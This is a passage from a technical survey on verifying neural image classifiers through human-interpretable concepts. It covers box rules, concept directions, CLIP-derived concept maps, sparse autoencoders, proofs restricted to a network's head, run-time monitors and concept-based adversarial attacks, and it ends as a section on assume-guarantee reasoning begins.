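Suppose a classifier processes a photograph of a truck. A single neuron's activation is one of the n numbers in h, and the class label "truck" is the head's output. Whether the photograph contains wheels is an attribute of the input, which a person can record without running the network. The feature "wheels" is the value that s calculates from h. This value may not match the attribute, so a later section discusses whether features represent what they are named after. A verifier can work with the feature because s is a formula over activations.

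### Why one neuron rarely equals one feature

The simplest feature map would use one neuron per feature. But neurons in trained networks are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain this with a model in which the activations are a weighted sum:

h = f1·w1 + f2·w2 + … + fd·wd.

Here fi is the value of feature i, and wi is its direction, a list with one number for each neuron. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to only one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but rotating back recovers the feature values exactly.

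Superposition is harder to undo. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, so some of the features' directions must overlap. For example, a single neuron can carry two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = f1 − f2. We can read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both are present. If each feature is independently present in one input in 100, both are present in one input in 10,000, and this method recovers 99 per cent of each feature's variance, compared with half for the best linear formula.

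Those figures are averages, but a proof has to cover rare inputs too. h is 0 both when the two features are present and when they are absent, so no function of h can distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises with three features in two neurons. Shi and colleagues place the directions 120 degrees apart, which allows exact recovery of any feature that occurs alone, but if all three occur equally strongly, their sum is zero.

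Superposition also reduces the accuracy of linear feature maps, which add almost no computation to verification. In theoretical models, a linear map that recovers every combination of up to k nonzero features needs a layer whose width grows nearly as k². A method that searches for a small set of features to explain h needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to k, but the verifier would then have to reason about the search too. These results assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a trained network's activations are sums of feature directions.

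### Boxes over a few neurons

A box rule sets limits on some of a layer's neurons:

if lj ≤ hj ≤ uj for every neuron j in a chosen set, then the feature is present.

A separate rule can specify when the feature is absent, and if the activations satisfy no rule, the feature's presence is undetermined. Limits on individual neurons are the easiest constraints for a verifier to use, since interval arithmetic already works with them.

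The method for finding box rules began as a way to explain a network's answers. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for patterns of active and inactive neurons that imply a particular output. In their example, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the later layers choose class 1 if ReLU(0.5h1 − 0.2h2) is greater than ReLU(0.1h2 − 0.5h1). The method starts from a few inputs:

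| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | no |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | no |

A decision tree sorts these inputs by checking one condition at a time, such as whether h2 is active. Both inputs with h1 active and h2 inactive belong to class 1, so this pattern is pure, and the method keeps it as a rule. The two inputs with both neurons active belong to different classes, so the method discards that pattern.

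The pure rule is true for every input, because if h2 = 0 and h1 is positive, the first expression is positive and the second is 0. However, a rule can be pure on the examples and still be false. The rule "h1 > 0.5 and h2 ≤ 4" covers exactly the three class 1 inputs in the table, but the input (2.3, 1.7) also satisfies it and is in class 2. Gopinath and colleagues therefore checked patterns with Reluplex, and they used one as an intermediate step in proofs about ACAS Xu.

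Their later tool also learns rules with thresholds. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) reports that one such rule, for the handwritten digit 5, was proved in 15 seconds. This was an easy case because the rule sets limits on the ten output scores that determine the answer.

Feature-guided analysis, introduced in 2023, uses the same method but replaces the network's answer with a human label. It has five steps:

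1. People label a set of images according to whether a feature is present.
2. The network processes the images, and the method records the activations at a chosen layer.
3. A decision tree learns to predict the label from the activations. Each path through the tree is a series of thresholds, which together form a box.
4. The method discards every path that leads to a mixture of labels. From the pure rules that remain, the developers chose the one that covered the most images with the feature.
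5. They tested this rule on images that the tree had not used.

The human label has no formula, so a verifier can only assume such a rule, and the evidence for the rule comes from test images. Precision is the share of images inside the box that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that fall inside the box.

### Results on a runway and a road

The first case study was TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line from camera images. The developers worked with domain experts to list ten features, including the centre line, shadows, skid marks, weather and time of day. They labelled 450 images by hand and used half to learn the rules and half to test them. All 450 showed cloudy daytime conditions with good visibility, so they could not learn rules for night or fog. The rules used neurons from three late layers,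 which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons.

The second was YOLOv4-Tiny, an object detector the developers trained on street scenes. The dataset already had labels for pedestrians and vehicles, so they could use 2,000 images for learning and another 2,000 for testing. The chosen layer has 798,720 neurons. The developers summarise the rules as having 10 to 25 terms and a precision of 69 to 74 per cent. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, reprint the full results, in which the rules have 10 to 29 terms and a precision of 69 to 91 per cent. The table gives some of the rules from both studies, with their precision and recall on the test images.

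| Network | Feature | Terms | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Centre line present | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| TaxiNet | Centre line absent | 2 | 100 | 12 |
| TaxiNet | Shadow present | 3 | 100 | 69 |
| TaxiNet | Position: on | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian present | 25 | 70 | 35 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Pedestrian absent | 14 | 77 | 22 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | Vehicle present | 20 | 91 | 59 |
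| YOLOv4-Tiny | Parked vehicle present | 10 | 71 | 20 |

Surprisingly, 25 neurons out of almost 800,000 can provide some information about whether an image contains a pedestrian. The precisions of the two pedestrian rules add up to 147 per cent. If both rules were guesses, the total would be about 100 per cent, since every image either has a pedestrian or does not.

For verification, low recall is the more serious problem. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car brakes whenever a pedestrian is present, and replaces "a pedestrian is present" with the box. The proof covers only the 35 per cent of pedestrian images that fall inside the box. Low precision makes the requirement too strict, because the car must also brake for the 30 per cent of images in the box that show no pedestrian. The proof may fail even though the network behaves well.

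A large layer also makes it easy to find pure rules by chance. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman looked for rules that predict whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would classify an image correctly. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images. On the training images, their rule for correct answers covered 92 per cent of the correctly classified images and none of the misclassified ones. On the test images, the reported percentages imply that it covered 69 of the 100 that CLIP classified correctly and 34 of the 49 that it got wrong. That is 69 per cent of each group, so the rule did not help predict CLIP's errors.

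Formica and colleagues could not repeat the original experiments because TaxiNet belongs to Boeing and the retrained detector was not available. They wrote their own version of the method and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision was above 99 per cent on both, and recall was 60 per cent for digits and 46 per cent for lymphomas. The features were all classes or groups of classes, such as "line" for the digits 1, 4 and 7, and many of the digit rules also set limits on the scores from which the network picks its answer. The high precision is therefore weak evidence that the method would work as well for features such as shadows or pedestrians, which are not among the network's answers.

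In the replication, recall varied by feature and by network. In the first digit network, the rule for 0 found 86 per cent of the zeros, but the rule for "circle" (0, 6, 8 and 9) found only 30 per cent of its digits. A single box fits a feature poorly when its examples form several separate clusters. Average recall rose from 46 per cent in the first lymphoma network to 84 per cent in the second, which differed mainly in using dropout (a training technique that switches off random neurons).

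Using several boxes for one feature raises recall. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) joins rules from the same tree with "or". No input can follow two paths through a tree, so the boxes don't overlap and their recalls add up. Joining the ten best rules raised recall on test images by about 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphomas, and lowered precision by less than one point. The verifier then has to check up to ten boxes instead of one.

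### Directions in activation space

A feature that is spread thinly over many neurons does not fit a box with a few terms. A direction handles this by giving every neuron a weight:

s(h) = v·h = v1h1 + v2h2 + … + vnhn.

The feature counts as present when s(h) = v·h is at least a threshold t. This condition is a single linear inequality, so it needs no additional ReLUs, though it can involve every neuron in the layer. The map h1 − h2 from the |x1 − x2| network is a direction with weights 1 and −1.

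In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) learn such directions from examples. To find one for stripes, they run photographs of striped objects and random photographs through the network, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector v. In some experiments, 30 photographs of a concept were enough.

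They then measure how much the concept affects an answer. If g(h) is the head's score for "zebra", the sensitivity to stripes is

S = ∇g(h)·v,

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes. The share of zebra photographs for which S is positive summarises the effect for the whole class.

Kim and colleagues warn that a classifier will find a direction even for a meaningless concept, such as a random set of photographs. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs for comparison, and keep a concept only if the share of positive sensitivities differs consistently from one half. This guards against accidental directions, but it is a statistical test on sampled photographs, so it doesn't bound the sensitivity S over a region.

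Overlapping features also affect what a direction measures. In the model of superposition above, the reading is

v·h = (v·w1)f1 + (v·w2)f2 + … + (v·wd)fd,

so a direction for wheels also picks up any other feature whose direction is not perpendicular to v. If trucks in the training photographs usually have both wheels and metal surfaces, v may respond to metal. A threshold that works on the photographs can then fail on a wooden cart.

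### Directions from a text encoder

Collecting labelled photographs for every concept takes work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take the directions from CLIP instead. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training brings each image and its caption close together in the same space. To get a direction c for "wheels", Mangal and colleagues write several captions that mention wheels and average their text encodings. The strength of the concept in an image with encoding a is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

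cos(a, c) = a·c / (‖a‖‖c‖).

This measures concepts inside CLIP, but the network under analysis is usually a different one. Including CLIP in the proof would add its entire image encoder to the verification problem. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by learning a matrix M and a vector b that translate the smaller network's activations h into CLIP's space. They choose M and b to make Mh + b as close as possible to a on a set of training images. The concept's strength then becomes cos(Mh + b, c). Neither step requires images labeled with concepts, but the translation is approximate.

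The cosine is not linear, because it divides by the length of Mh + b. This matters less when a specification compares two concepts, for example by requiring that wheels be stronger than ears whenever the network answers "truck". Both sides have the same length in the denominator, so it cancels, which leaves

(c1/‖c1‖ − c2/‖c2‖)·(Mh + b) > 0.

This comparison is linear in h. A fixed threshold on a concept's strength, such as 0.3, is harder to verify because the length of h remains in the formula, and a verifier built for linear constraints has to approximate it. Mangal and colleagues also define a concept's presence by comparison. An image contains wheels if wheels are stronger than every concept on a list. In practice, the list contains only concepts irrelevant to the image. The verifier receives one linear inequality for each concept on the list.

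### Sparse autoencoders

Boxes and directions both start from a feature that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder learns features without labels, and people name them afterwards. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic version, which first encodes the activations as m feature values and then decodes these to reconstruct the activations:

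- a = ReLU(h·Wenc + benc)
- ĥ = a·Wdec + bdec

Each row of the matrix Wdec is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction ĥ. The dictionary is much larger than the layer, so m is far greater than n. Training minimises the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|a1| + |a2| + … + |am|).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. To name a feature in a language model, researchers often collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

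A low reconstruction error means that the dictionary describes the activations well, but it does not guarantee that the dictionary has recovered the features that produced them. For the single neuron h = f1 − f2, an autoencoder with a1 = ReLU(h), a2 = ReLU(−h) and ĥ = a1 − a2 reproduces h exactly for every input. But when both original features are present, h is 0, so a1 and a2 are also 0 and neither feature is detected.

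An autoencoder feature can be a constraint that takes little computation to handle. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a ReLU feature is active exactly when h lies on one side of a flat boundary. "Feature 17 is active" is therefore one linear inequality, as it is for a direction, and "features 17 and 40 are both active" is two linear inequalities. The region where they hold is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite set of active ReLU features can pick out a concept exactly only if no other examples lie within the convex hull of the concept's own examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. The same limit applies to single boxes and directions, because they also define convex regions.

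Some newer autoencoders are harder to encode in a verifier. Top-K autoencoders keep only the k largest feature values and set the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active depends on all the others. The region where it is active may not be convex and can consist of several pieces. A verifier would have to compare the feature's value with those of the other features instead of checking one inequality.

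Verification takes much more computation if the proof uses the whole dictionary, for example to replace h with ĥ and pass it to the head. Each feature then adds a ReLU, so a layer with 768 activations and a dictionary eight times as large gains 6,144 ReLUs, about twenty times as many as an ACAS Xu network has, and 9.4 million weights. Sparsity helps only to a limited extent, because different inputs in the region can activate different features. Even if only a few are active on any one input, the verifier has to consider every feature that might switch on or off. The proof must also account for the residual h − ĥ, which contains whatever the dictionary fails to capture. A later section covers how large the residual is and whether the features are stable.

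Little has been published on autoencoder features in formal proofs, and as of late 2026 no published method appears to prove a property of these features for every input in a region. The closest work is statistical. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) aims to control the rate of false discoveries when selecting features, which could help an engineer decide which ones to include in a specification.

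## Proving properties stated in terms of features

A feature map turns "wheels are present" into a constraint on the activations of one layer. A verifier can therefore check a property about wheels by analyzing the network only from that layer onward. This makes the problem smaller, and engineers no longer have to express the property in pixels.

### Cutting the network at the features

The verifier's input is w, the activations at the cut between the encoder and the head. The verifier searches a region of these activations for a violation of the property.

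Suppose w consists of two numbers, w1 and w2, each between 0 and 1, and that

- the head answers "truck" if w1 ≥ w2
- the strength of wheels is 0.6w1 + 0.1w2
- the strength of ears is 0.1w1 + 0.8w2

The property is that whenever the head answers "truck", wheels are stronger than ears. Wheels exceed ears by 0.5w1 − 0.7w2, so this difference must be positive wherever w1 ≥ w2. At (1, 1) it is −0.2, so the property is false. No other point gives a larger violation, because the difference is at least −0.2w1 when w2 ≤ w1.

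The property does hold in a smaller region. If w1 is at least 0.8 and w2 is at most 0.5, the difference is at least 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05.

Both results concern activations, not images. If the encoder never produces (1, 1) from a real photograph, the counterexample is spurious. If a photograph of a truck produces (0.7, 0.6), the proof for the smaller region doesn't cover it. The value of a proof about the head therefore depends on how the region relates to the activations the encoder produces, and that relationship must be proved separately.

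### A language for properties of concepts

Mangal and colleagues developed this approach most fully in 2024. Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. The statement predict(c) means the classifier assigns the input to class c. The strength predicate, con1 > con2, means concept con1 is stronger in the input than concept con2. Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not".

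One of their example specifications requires the answer to be "truck" or "car" if an image contains metal and wheels but no ears. Another is

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears.

A specification of this second form relates two quantities that both depend on w, and it can hold even if the head makes no use of wheels. In the smaller region of the example above, wheels exceed ears at every point, so the property would hold there for any head. Mangal and colleagues describe such specifications as formal explanations because they check that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, but this overstates what the specifications show.

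In Con_spec, the meaning of a concept such as "wheels" comes from a separate function, the concept representation map, which gives each concept a strength for each input. A specification holds for a network, a concept map and a set of inputs B if it is true for every input in B. The proof is therefore sound only relative to the concept map, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the map's "wheels" matches what people mean by wheels.

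### Why checking the head is enough

The concept map uses the translation into CLIP's space described earlier, so a concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between Mw + b and the concept's direction. The head also computes the network's answer from w, so an image affects both the concept's strength and the answer only through w.

It follows that a specification holds for the whole network on a set of inputs B exactly when it holds for the head on the set of activations that the encoder produces from B (Theorem 1 of the paper). The proof first shows that each basic statement has the same truth value on an input as on the activations. Joining statements with "and", "or" and "not" preserves this, so the result extends to every specification in the language.

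The theorem would fail if the concept strengths came from CLIP's own image encoder. Two images could then have the same activations w but different strengths for wheels, and the head alone would not determine whether the specification holds. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) also learns maps from a vision model to CLIP and back, but uses them to explain the model's behaviour through concepts rather than to prove properties.

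Theorem 1 requires the exact set of activations that the encoder produces, which is very hard to compute for a large encoder, so a verifier has to use a simpler region. If the region contains the exact set, a proof covers every input in B, but a counterexample may be spurious. If the region omits part of the set, a proof doesn't cover the inputs that produce the omitted activations.

### Trucks, cars and 522 predicates

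Mangal and colleagues tested the method on RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, including truck, car, cat and frog. People had annotated each photograph with 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and hairy. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. For trucks, the relevant attributes were wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these six with each of the other twelve gives 72 strength predicates that trucks should satisfy, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes together give 522 predicates.

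Mangal and colleagues analysed ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier that labels 96.73 per cent of the test images correctly. They cut it just before its last layer, where it has 512 activations. The head, which is the part after the cut, is a single linear layer with ten outputs and no activation functions. It has 5,130 parameters and the translation into CLIP's space has 262,656, so most of the numbers in the verification problem come from the translation.

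On test images, the translation had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79 per cent of the variance in CLIP's encodings. It is hard to say how much of the remaining 21 per cent is due to flaws in the translation, because R² counts every difference from CLIP as an error, even when the translation correctly carries over a mistake by ResNet18. For example, CLIP classified one photograph of a plane correctly, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. CLIP's classifier also output "ship" when it was given the translated ResNet18 activations. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces don't align perfectly, but a good translation should give the same result.

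They also measured how often the predicates held on test images of the right class. For trucks, the rates were high except for predicates involving text. They attempted formal verification only for predicates that held on more than 95 per cent of the relevant training images.

### The linear program

To check whether "truck" implies wheels > ears, a solver looks for a violation. It searches for activations w that satisfy four conditions:

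1. Each activation lies between its lower and upper bound in the region.
2. The head's score for "truck" is at least as high as its score for each of the nine other classes.
3. The vector z equals Mw + b.
4. Ears are stronger than wheels by more than ε.

The solver maximizes ε. If the maximum is positive, the specification is false in the region, and ε measures the size of the violation. In the two-neuron example, the maximum is 0.2, at (1, 1).

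All four conditions are linear. The second is linear because the head is, and the fourth because the length of z cancels when one compares two cosines. The off-the-shelf solver SCIP took at most a few seconds for each specification.

This speed depends on the head being one linear layer. With no ReLUs, the solver has no cases to split, and linear programs of this size are easy to solve. A head with several ReLU layers would require case splitting and, as Mangal and colleagues note, a more powerful solver. Their experiment shows that a proof can be fast when it leaves out almost the whole network, but not how the time would grow if the cut came earlier.

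### Properties that hold only in small regions

Mangal and colleagues did not try to cover every possible input. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, and they found that checking specifications on such inputs usually fails without producing useful counterexamples. They drew boxes around the activations of real images instead, in three ways:

- **A1** takes all images that the network assigns to a class and records the lowest and highest value of each activation.
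- **A2** does the same, but only with images that the network classifies correctly.
- **A3** uses patterns of active and inactive neurons, found with the method of Gopinath and colleagues, to divide a class's images into groups. Each group gets its own box. This gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

The violations were smaller for A2 than for A1, and smaller still for A3. In the class-wide boxes for trucks, rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > coloured eyes had a large violation. Different A3 boxes satisfied different specifications. Two truck boxes and one car box satisfied all of them, but each contained only a single point, so a proof for that box shows nothing more than running the network once on that image would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they compare their results to proofs of local robustness.

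Using boxes is part of the problem. Suppose two photographs of trucks in the example have activations (0.6, 0.1) and (1, 0.6). Wheels exceed ears by 0.23 in the first and by 0.08 in the second. The smallest box around both points also contains (0.6, 0.6), where the head still outputs "truck" but ears exceed wheels by 0.12. Neither photograph's activations are close to this corner. A box over 512 activations has up to 2^512 corners, and the solver searches the whole box for the worst point.

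The results were worse when Mangal and colleagues used CLIP itself as the classifier. They centred each box on a class's average encoding and extended it 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each direction. The solver found a counterexample for every specification in every box, and the largest violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

That growth exaggerates the change in the concepts. The program drops the length of z, so ε is this length times the difference between two cosines. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so a violation of 6 requires a z of length 3 or more. Larger boxes contain longer vectors, which raises ε even if the angles stay the same.

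A region that follows the concepts might work better than a box. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) confines each change in meaning to a subspace of the embedding space and certifies the model's answers under such changes. A subspace excludes most of the combinations that a box allows. The method assumes that the model's similarity scores measure how strongly a concept is present. Under this assumption, if an encoding is a weighted sum of concept directions, the strengths add up with the same weights.

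### Errors that a proof about the head misses

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same ResNet18 and translation to locate errors statistically. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. For each of these 145, Hu and colleagues translated ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space and applied CLIP's classifier. In 61 cases this gave a wrong class, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's encoder, because the activations already pointed to the wrong class. In the other 84 it gave the correct class, so they attributed the error to ResNet18's head.

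They tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomised the weights of two neurons in each convolutional layer of the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they randomised weights in the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method therefore usually finds the damaged part of the network, at least when the damage is severe.

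Deliberate attacks mostly affect the encoder. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, ResNet18's accuracy fell to zero, and 93.27 per cent of the errors were encoder errors. A proof about the head starts from the activations, so it can't be used to detect that the encoder has mapped a slightly altered image of a cat to activations that resemble those for a truck.

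A specification such as "truck implies wheels above ears" would not catch the mistake either, because proving it shows only that the concept strengths are consistent with the network's answer. Hu and colleagues found that attacked images that ResNet18 mistook for trucks satisfied most of the predicates expected of trucks. The encoder had given these images truck-like activations, so the concept strengths and the answer agreed, but both were wrong.

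Hu and colleagues also used the predicates to flag suspicious images while the network runs. They compared the pattern of true and false predicates on each new image with stored patterns from clean and attacked images. They detected 67.8 per cent of the images from the attack above and correctly passed 79.2 per cent of clean images.

The results for ordinary misclassifications are unclear. The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80 per cent, but the overall detection rate in its results is 16.3 per cent. That rate is lower than the rate for any single class, so it cannot be an average of them. The test also included only about 40 misclassified images.

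### Learning the condition and monitoring the region

Four years before Con_spec, *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2020) applied the same cut to a self-driving network that Audi had developed as a backup for the main system. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation directly from camera images. A typical requirement is that it never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

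The second half of this requirement is a set of linear inequalities on the output. For the first half, Cheng and colleagues trained a small additional network called the input property characterizer. It takes the activations of a layer near the output and predicts whether the road bends to the right. People label the training images, and the characterizer must classify all of them correctly. The verifier then searches for activations for which the characterizer predicts a right bend and the steering output is unsafe. Unlike the linear program above, this problem contains ReLUs, so they used an exact method that splits the problem into cases.

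They considered three regions for the activations:

- The set of all real-valued activations is always sound, because it contains everything the encoder could produce. It is usually far too large for a proof to succeed.
- Bounds computed layer by layer from the permitted pixel values are also sound, but they are loose. The resulting counterexamples correspond to images unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture, and experts reject them.
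- The range of activations on the training images is much tighter, but new images may fall outside it.

Cheng and colleagues chose the third and added a run-time monitor. If a neuron's value on the training images ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that it stays within these limits, and the monitor raises a warning whenever it doesn't. The proof holds only under this condition, which the car can check on every image with little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway. The same safeguard could work for the boxes of Mangal and colleagues. A smaller region makes the proof easier but leads to more warnings, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their monitor would raise one.

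Limits on individual neurons were often too loose here as well, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. For the two truck photographs above, w1 − w2 is 0.5 and 0.4, so the new constraint is that w1 − w2 lies between 0.4 and 0.5. This excludes the corner (0.6, 0.6), and wheels then exceed ears by at least 0.08 throughout the region. The property that failed in the box now holds, and the region still contains both photographs.

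With these constraints, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and they suspect the network itself is at fault. The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes, so a monitor would have to detect any conditions elsewhere that produce activations unlike those from the training data.

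Some conditions could not be learned. When Cheng and colleagues trained a characterizer to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information its output doesn't need, so the late layers may no longer record those vehicles. This limits how late the network can be cut, because a later cut leaves a smaller head to verify but fewer features that can be read from the activations.

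The characterizer can also make mistakes on new images. Let γ be the probability that an image has the property and the characterizer fails to detect it. The proof does not cover such images, so Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. The guarantee also requires the network to behave safely on any training images that the characterizer misses.

1 − γ can be misleading when the condition is rare. If pedestrians appear in 1 per cent of images and the characterizer misses half of them, γ is 0.005 and the guarantee is 99.5 per cent, but the proof does not cover half of the images that contain a pedestrian. Recall is therefore the number that matters, as it is for box rules.

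### Searching for violations from the pixels

A verifier that starts at the cut can return activations that no image produces. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for violations in the images themselves. Ordinary adversarial attacks make small changes to an image until the network's answer changes. Their version makes small changes until the network violates a rule about concepts, such as

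red and octagonal ⟹ stop sign.

Dankworth and Schwalbe attach a linear detector for each concept to a hidden layer, and different concepts can use different layers. This responds to Mangal and colleagues, who read every concept from the same layer. Simple visual concepts such as colour may appear in early layers and fade later, which fits the difficulty Cheng and colleagues had with adjacent lanes. Dankworth and Schwalbe also object that CLIP's text encodings may not separate similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon.

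The attack works by increasing a number, so it replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1. One option is to multiply these values. If the network's outputs are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign, the violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.504. Any standard gradient-based attack can then adjust the pixels to raise this number.

Dankworth and Schwalbe argue that concepts shrink the search space. An ordinary attack succeeds on any altered image that the network no longer recognises as a stop sign. An attack on the rule that a red octagon is a stop sign succeeds only if the network also detects red and an octagon, so successful attacks on the rule are a subset of successful ordinary attacks.

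Each concept adds a constraint that eliminates candidate violations. This can help a method that has to rule out every violation. An attack needs to find only one, but that may be harder when fewer exist.

The paper sketches an exhaustive search that works backwards from the output. Each detected concept corresponds to one side of a flat boundary in its layer. The search starts with the activations that violate the rule, computes which activations one layer earlier could lead to them, and keeps only those on the correct side of any concept boundary in that layer. If no activations remain, the rule holds.

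Dankworth and Schwalbe expect each step to take little computation, but the backward step is harder than they suggest because of the ReLUs. In the network that computes |x1 − x2|, the single inequality h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 on the hidden neurons corresponds to two separate input regions, one where x1 is larger by at least 0.5 and one where x2 is. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as it does in branch-and-bound.

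The attack always returns a real input to the network, so its counterexamples are never artefacts of a loose region, but they may be artefacts of the concept detectors. For example, an attack on the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" can succeed by fooling the octagon detector while the network still recognises the sign. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect attacks on concepts to be easier in general than attacks on the network's logic, because the detectors are imperfect. An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that the rule holds.

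The 2025 paper was a proposal without experiments. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal on image classifiers and a security-related code-processing task in a longer paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*. Retraining networks on the altered inputs kept the robustness gains of ordinary adversarial training and removed more of the networks' reliance on misleading cues. These results support using concept-based attacks for training, which is a different use from verification.

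### Why a prover-verifier game is not a proof

Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, use the words "verifier", "completeness" and "soundness" in a different sense. Their system, NCV, is a new classifier and does not analyse an existing one. A fixed concept extractor turns an image into concept values. Three networks then train together:

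- Merlin selects a few concepts that help to identify the right class.
- Morgana selects a few concepts that lead to a wrong answer.
- Arthur, the "verifier", sees only the selected concepts and either names a class or abstains.

Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the right class when shown Merlin's selection. Soundness is the probability that he names the right class or abstains when shown Morgana's. Turan and colleagues compared NCV with an ordinary image classifier (ResNet) and with Pixel-MAC, an earlier version of the game in which Merlin and Morgana select pixels. The table gives the results as percentages.

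| Data | ResNet accuracy | Pixel-MAC completeness | Pixel-MAC soundness | NCV completeness | NCV soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45 | 15.27 | 96.31 | 83.32 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet-1k | 76.01 | 35.06 | 99.65 | 67.04 | 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 65.80 | 42.57 | 97.70 | 75.42 | 97.87 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71 | 97.61 | 99.88 | 97.89 | 100.00 |

Concepts make the game workable on large images, where selecting pixels fails. High soundness means little on its own, because an Arthur that always abstained would score 100 per cent. Pixel-MAC reaches 96.31 per cent soundness on CIFAR-100 but identifies only 15.27 per cent of the images.

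Even a soundness of 100 per cent does not show that Arthur can't be misled, because it is measured on a finite set of images and covers only the selections that one trained Morgana made. Turan and colleagues state that their results apply only to the adversary they trained. On the photographic data sets, each selection contains 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000, so a formal proof would have to cover more than 10^92 selections per image.

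The theory behind the game does give a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on quantities that nobody can generally measure. It concerns Merlin's precision for a class, which is roughly how reliably the selected concepts determine whether an image belongs to that class. If εc and εs are the error rates for completeness and soundness, the precision is at least

1 − εc − (κεs/α) / (1 − εc + κεs/(αB)).

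Here B measures how unequal the class sizes are, and κ measures how far concepts can be concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. α measures Morgana's success at finding misleading concepts relative to Merlin's success at finding helpful ones.

With εc = 0.1, εs = 0.001 and κ = B = 1, the precision is at least 0.899 if Morgana is as capable as Merlin (α = 1). If α is 0.001, the bound falls to 0.374, even with the same measured error rates. A weak Morgana can thus make Arthur look reliable. Turan and colleagues gave Merlin and Morgana the same architecture, which suggests that α is not tiny, but they did not estimate α. They treat the theory as motivation and don't claim that it certifies their classifiers.

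The game also begins after the concept extractor has run. If a small change to the pixels alters the concept values, Merlin, Morgana and Arthur all receive the wrong concepts, and completeness and soundness measured on unaltered images do not reflect this. NCV therefore has the same gap as a proof about the head, which does not establish whether the encoder produces the right activations.

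## Proving a network in parts and joining the proofs

A proof about the head covers an image only if the encoder maps that image into the region the proof assumes, and that must be proved separately. Researchers have combined proofs about the parts of a system for more than four decades, using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning because the proof about one part guarantees a fact that the proof about the next part assumes.

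### The rule and the possible saving

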